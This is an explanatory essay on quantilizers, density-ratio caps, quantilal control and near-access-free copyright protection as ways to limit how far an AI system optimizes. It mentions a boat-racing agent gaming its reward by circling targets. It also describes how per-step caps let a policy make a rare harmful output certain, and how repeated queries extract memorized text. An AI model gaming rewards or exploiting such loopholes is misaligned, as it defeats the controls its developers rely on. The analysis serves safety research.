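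In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, for example because a sensor fails there. Their main theorem on quantilization assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there. It also assumes that good states are plentiful, meaning that for any threshold t between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1−t of the states have a true reward of t or more.

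The agent explores, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least t. If a fraction ε of all states is corrupt, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most ε/(1−t). The expected true reward is therefore at least

t · ( 1 − ε/(1−t) ).

If a fraction ε of states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √ε, which guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √ε)² out of a possible 1. With 0.1 percent of states corrupt, the guarantee is 0.94. The agent then chooses from at least 3.2 percent of the states, so it makes each state at most 32 times as likely as a uniform choice would. It therefore lands in a corrupt state at most 3.2 percent of the time. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can get almost no true reward.

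They also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning mostly takes the action with the highest estimated reward, while the softmax agent takes actions with higher estimated rewards more often.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, t = 0.2 | Quantilizer, t = 0.5 | Quantilizer, t = 0.8 |
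|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

An agent equally likely to choose each goal tile or the corrupt tile would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 in the three rows. The quantilizers came close to these averages with two or four goal tiles, but with a single goal tile, those using the two higher thresholds scored far lower. The quantilizers' results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

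The loss in observed reward can be modest. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race, which scored only about 20 percent more than winning. Everitt and colleagues expect that a quantilizer could give up about that much reward and choose from many winning strategies.

### Caps multiply over steps

A cap of c on each token's density ratio allows the ratio for a response of T tokens to reach c to the power T. With a cap of 1.01, that ratio can reach a billion after about 2,083 tokens.

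For example, suppose the reference sometimes starts to write harmful instructions but has about a 1 percent chance of stopping at each token, so it completes 2,083 tokens about once in a billion attempts. A policy that never stops early raises the probability of continuing from 0.99 to 1 at each token, a ratio of 1.01, and completes the instructions every time. Similarly, an agent that chooses from the top half of the reference's options at each of 30 steps can make a plan 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as likely.

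One solution is to cap the density ratio of the whole trajectory, the full sequence of actions and observations in an episode. Best-of-16 sampling does this when each draw is a complete trajectory. This is easy for text, but an agent acting in the world can't undo the other 15 attempts, so it would need an accurate simulator.

A trajectory cap also limits skill. Suppose a task takes 30 good choices and the reference makes each one half the time, so it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. A trajectory cap of 1,000 allows success about once in a million attempts, while a cap of 2 at every step allows it every time. But the per-step cap also allows a harmful 30-step plan with the same odds to succeed every time. A developer could instead divide a total cap among the steps. A total of 1,024, for instance, lets an agent choose from the top half of the reference's choices at ten steps if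 it follows the reference at all the others.

If each of m independent episodes has its own cap C, the chance that a harmful event occurs within at least one of them is at most m · C · p. This bound doesn't cover a harm that requires coordinated actions across all m episodes, because the combined density ratio can reach C^m.

Ranking whole policies instead of trajectories doesn't necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues point out that many high-reward policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state, in which case choosing randomly among them gives no protection. Their solution samples policies that get their reward from different states, but they say it is impractical.

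Quantilal control extends quantilization to Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It limits how often the agent visits each state, rather than the probability of each trajectory. Let z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let z0(s) be the reference's share. Each state has an unknown penalty of zero or more, and all we know is that the reference's average penalty is at most 1. As with a quantilizer's hidden costs, the worst-case average penalty equals the largest ratio z(s)/z0(s). The quantilal policy therefore maximizes

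expected reward − η · ( largest z(s)/z0(s) ),

where η is the weight given to the unknown penalty.

Suppose choosing from the top half at each of 30 steps leads to a state that the reference reaches at that time in only one episode in a billion. The ratio for this state is a billion, so the objective subtracts a billion times η, even though the increase is spread over 30 small steps.

With standard discounting, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. The policy may have to choose actions at random, which ordinary maximization never requires. But the algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, and the method assumes that harm adds up state by state. If harm depends on the order of events, each state must also record the history, so the number of states can grow exponentially with episode length.

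### Harmful plans with short descriptions

One objection to quantilizers is that they are no safer than an optimizer with a very short output. A quantilizer with fraction f scores as well as an optimizer that picks the best plan it can describe in log₂(1/f) bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. A fraction of one in a thousand corresponds to about 10 bits, and one in a billion to about 30.

The argument has two parts:

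1. Suppose the reference picks plans the way a random computer program would, so that a plan with an n-bit description has a probability of roughly 2^(−n). The best such plan then makes up about that share of the reference. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller f only chooses plans that score at least as well.
2. Use a pseudorandom number generator to list plans sampled from the reference. About one plan in 1/f is in the top fraction f, so the first one probably has a number not much larger than 1/f. Describing it takes about log₂(1/f) bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator. The optimizer can therefore choose a plan at least this good.

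According to this argument, if a 30-bit message from a powerful optimizer is too dangerous to act on, then so is the output of a quantilizer with f set to one in a billion.

Two agents can have equal scores and different risks. The optimizer always picks its highest-scoring plan, even if that plan is a disaster. The quantilizer's cap allows it to choose a disaster with certainty only if the disaster's reference probability is at least f.

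The first part of the argument also depends on the reference. If the reference imitates people, a harmful plan can be much rarer than its short description suggests. People hardly ever choose to release a deadly disease, though the plan can be described in a few words, and they often make coffee, though it takes many precise movements. With such a reference, a quantilizer with f = 1/4 is roughly a human imitator plus 2 bits of optimization, which select among things the human might have done anyway.

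This reply is weaker for learned imitators in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues showed that an ideal imitator can assign considerable probability to simple plans that the people it imitates would never carry out. A quantilizer's safety then depends on how well the imitator predicts people in those unfamiliar situations.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where such trusted distributions would come from and how to estimate their average error. They worry that lowering f will seem to keep improving performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

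They also object that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer, but this is less reassuring for an agent that imitates programmers, because programmers routinely write optimization software. The cap limits how often the agent builds a maximizer, but it doesn't limit what the maximizer does afterwards.

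### Enforcing a cap

Sampling can't prove that a policy stays within a cap. Suppose a policy produces a certain text once in a million responses, and the reference produces it once in 10¹⁵. The density ratio is a billion, but 10,000 samples from the policy have a 99 percent chance of missing the text.

Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because the procedure guarantees the cap. Rejection sampling can do the same for a trained policy. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use a version called CP-k in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. The system draws a response from the trained policy, calculates its probability under both models, and returns it only if the density ratio is at most a threshold K. Otherwise it draws again. If it accepts a fraction ν of the draws, every accepted response becomes 1/ν times as likely, so the final density ratio is at most K/ν.

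With K = 1,000 and half the draws accepted, the cap is 2,000. But if the trained policy differs greatly from the reference on some prompt, the acceptance rate ν is small there, and the cap becomes loose where the developer needs it. The developer can avoid this by returning a fresh response from the reference after the first rejection. Accepted responses then contribute at most K to the density ratio and fresh ones at most 1, so the ratio never exceeds K + 1, whatever the acceptance rate.

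A penalty during training gives no such guarantee. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, note that developers often clip the log ratio of each sampled response to a range from −τ to τ, because rare samples with extreme ratios can make training unstable. This limits the penalty but not the density ratio. With τ = 5, a policy that always shows a one-in-a-billion behavior receives a penalty of only 5β instead of 20.7β, so clipping raises the behavior's net reward. According to Tang and colleagues, more samples don't eliminate the mismatch between the clipped and exact objectives.

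GRPO and the older PPO algorithm also clip density ratios, but those ratios compare the current policy with the recent version that generated the samples. Clipping removes the incentive for the policy to move further in one update, but the policy can still do so, and changes can accumulate over many updates.

Developers can check a weaker condition by sampling. Suppose the responses with a density ratio above C have a total probability of at most δ under the trained policy. Then for any event A,

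π(A) ≤ C · p + δ.

We can prove this by splitting A into two groups. The responses with a ratio of at most C have a total probability of at most C · p, and the rest have at most δ. If a developer draws 3 million responses from the trained policy and none has a ratio above C, then δ is at most about one in a million, with 95 percent confidence. This estimate of δ applies only to prompts like those in the test.

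The slack δ must be smaller than the harm rate the developer will accept, because the harmful event could account for all of it. With δ = 1 percent, a one-in-a-billion behavior can still reach a probability of 1 percent. A KL budget alone gives only a very weak bound on δ. At C = 1 million, a budget of 10 nats allows δ as high as 0.75.

### Copyright as a worked example

Vyas and colleagues designed CP-k to stop generative models from copying protected works. To prove infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare the model with a "safe" model trained without the work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its max-divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most k bits. It can then copy a work at most 2^k times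 as often as the safe model does.

Density-ratio caps suit long texts because a model is very unlikely to copy one by accident. If the safe model would reproduce a passage with probability 10⁻³⁰, a cap of 20 bits limits the probability to about 10⁻²⁴, while a KL budget of 20 bits would let it reach 21 percent. Vyas and colleagues also define a version based on KL, but their guarantee for it requires the log density ratio to stay near its average except with probability δ, and δ appears in the bound. They consider the strict cap too demanding for some uses, since it can rule out models that are arguably safe.

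Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so they split the data into two halves and train one model on each. If each work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. One of their methods gives each response the smaller of its two probabilities under these models, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose each model spends half its probability on a text that only it has memorized, and the two agree on everything else. The combined model never recites either text, and every other response becomes twice as likely, which corresponds to a cap of 1 bit.

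In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025; not the Cohen behind the silent-teacher experiment) shows that this criterion doesn't prevent copying over repeated queries. For example, a safe model might answer every question with a fair coin toss, while a second model has memorized a text and correctly gives any bit of it that a user requests. Each answer is at most twice as likely as under the safe model, so the second model meets a cap of 1 bit. A user can still recover a 1,000-character text by asking 8,000 questions, one for each bit. Cohen proves that for any cap k above zero, a user can recover the entire dataset with more than 99 percent probability, though smaller values of k take more queries.

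A single prompt can also defeat the method that combines two models. If the prompt describes a book's ideas without quoting it, the model trained on the book may recite it while the other writes something else. Their outputs then overlap very little, and the rescaling makes the cap on that prompt too large to matter. Cohen constructs a training method for which the combined model recites the book with certainty. With CP-k, the same construction produces a model that sometimes never returns an answer.

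Cohen still thinks near access-freeness may offer useful protection in many ordinary situations. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi reported an attack that reliably made a protected model infringe, but Cohen considers the evidence inconclusive because they tested a modified version of CP-k.

Cohen instead proposes limiting each work's effect on the whole model through differentially private training. Adding or removing one item in the training data then changes the probability that training produces a model in any given set by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small slack. The limit covers everything a user does with the model, however many queries they make. The chance that the user copies any of N protected works is at most about e^ε · N times the chance that they would have copied a work using a model that was not trained on it.

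With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, this factor is about 30 million, and Cohen says the result is mostly of theoretical interest. The theorem also requires that no two training items derive from the same protected work, which is hard to ensure in the huge datasets used for large models.
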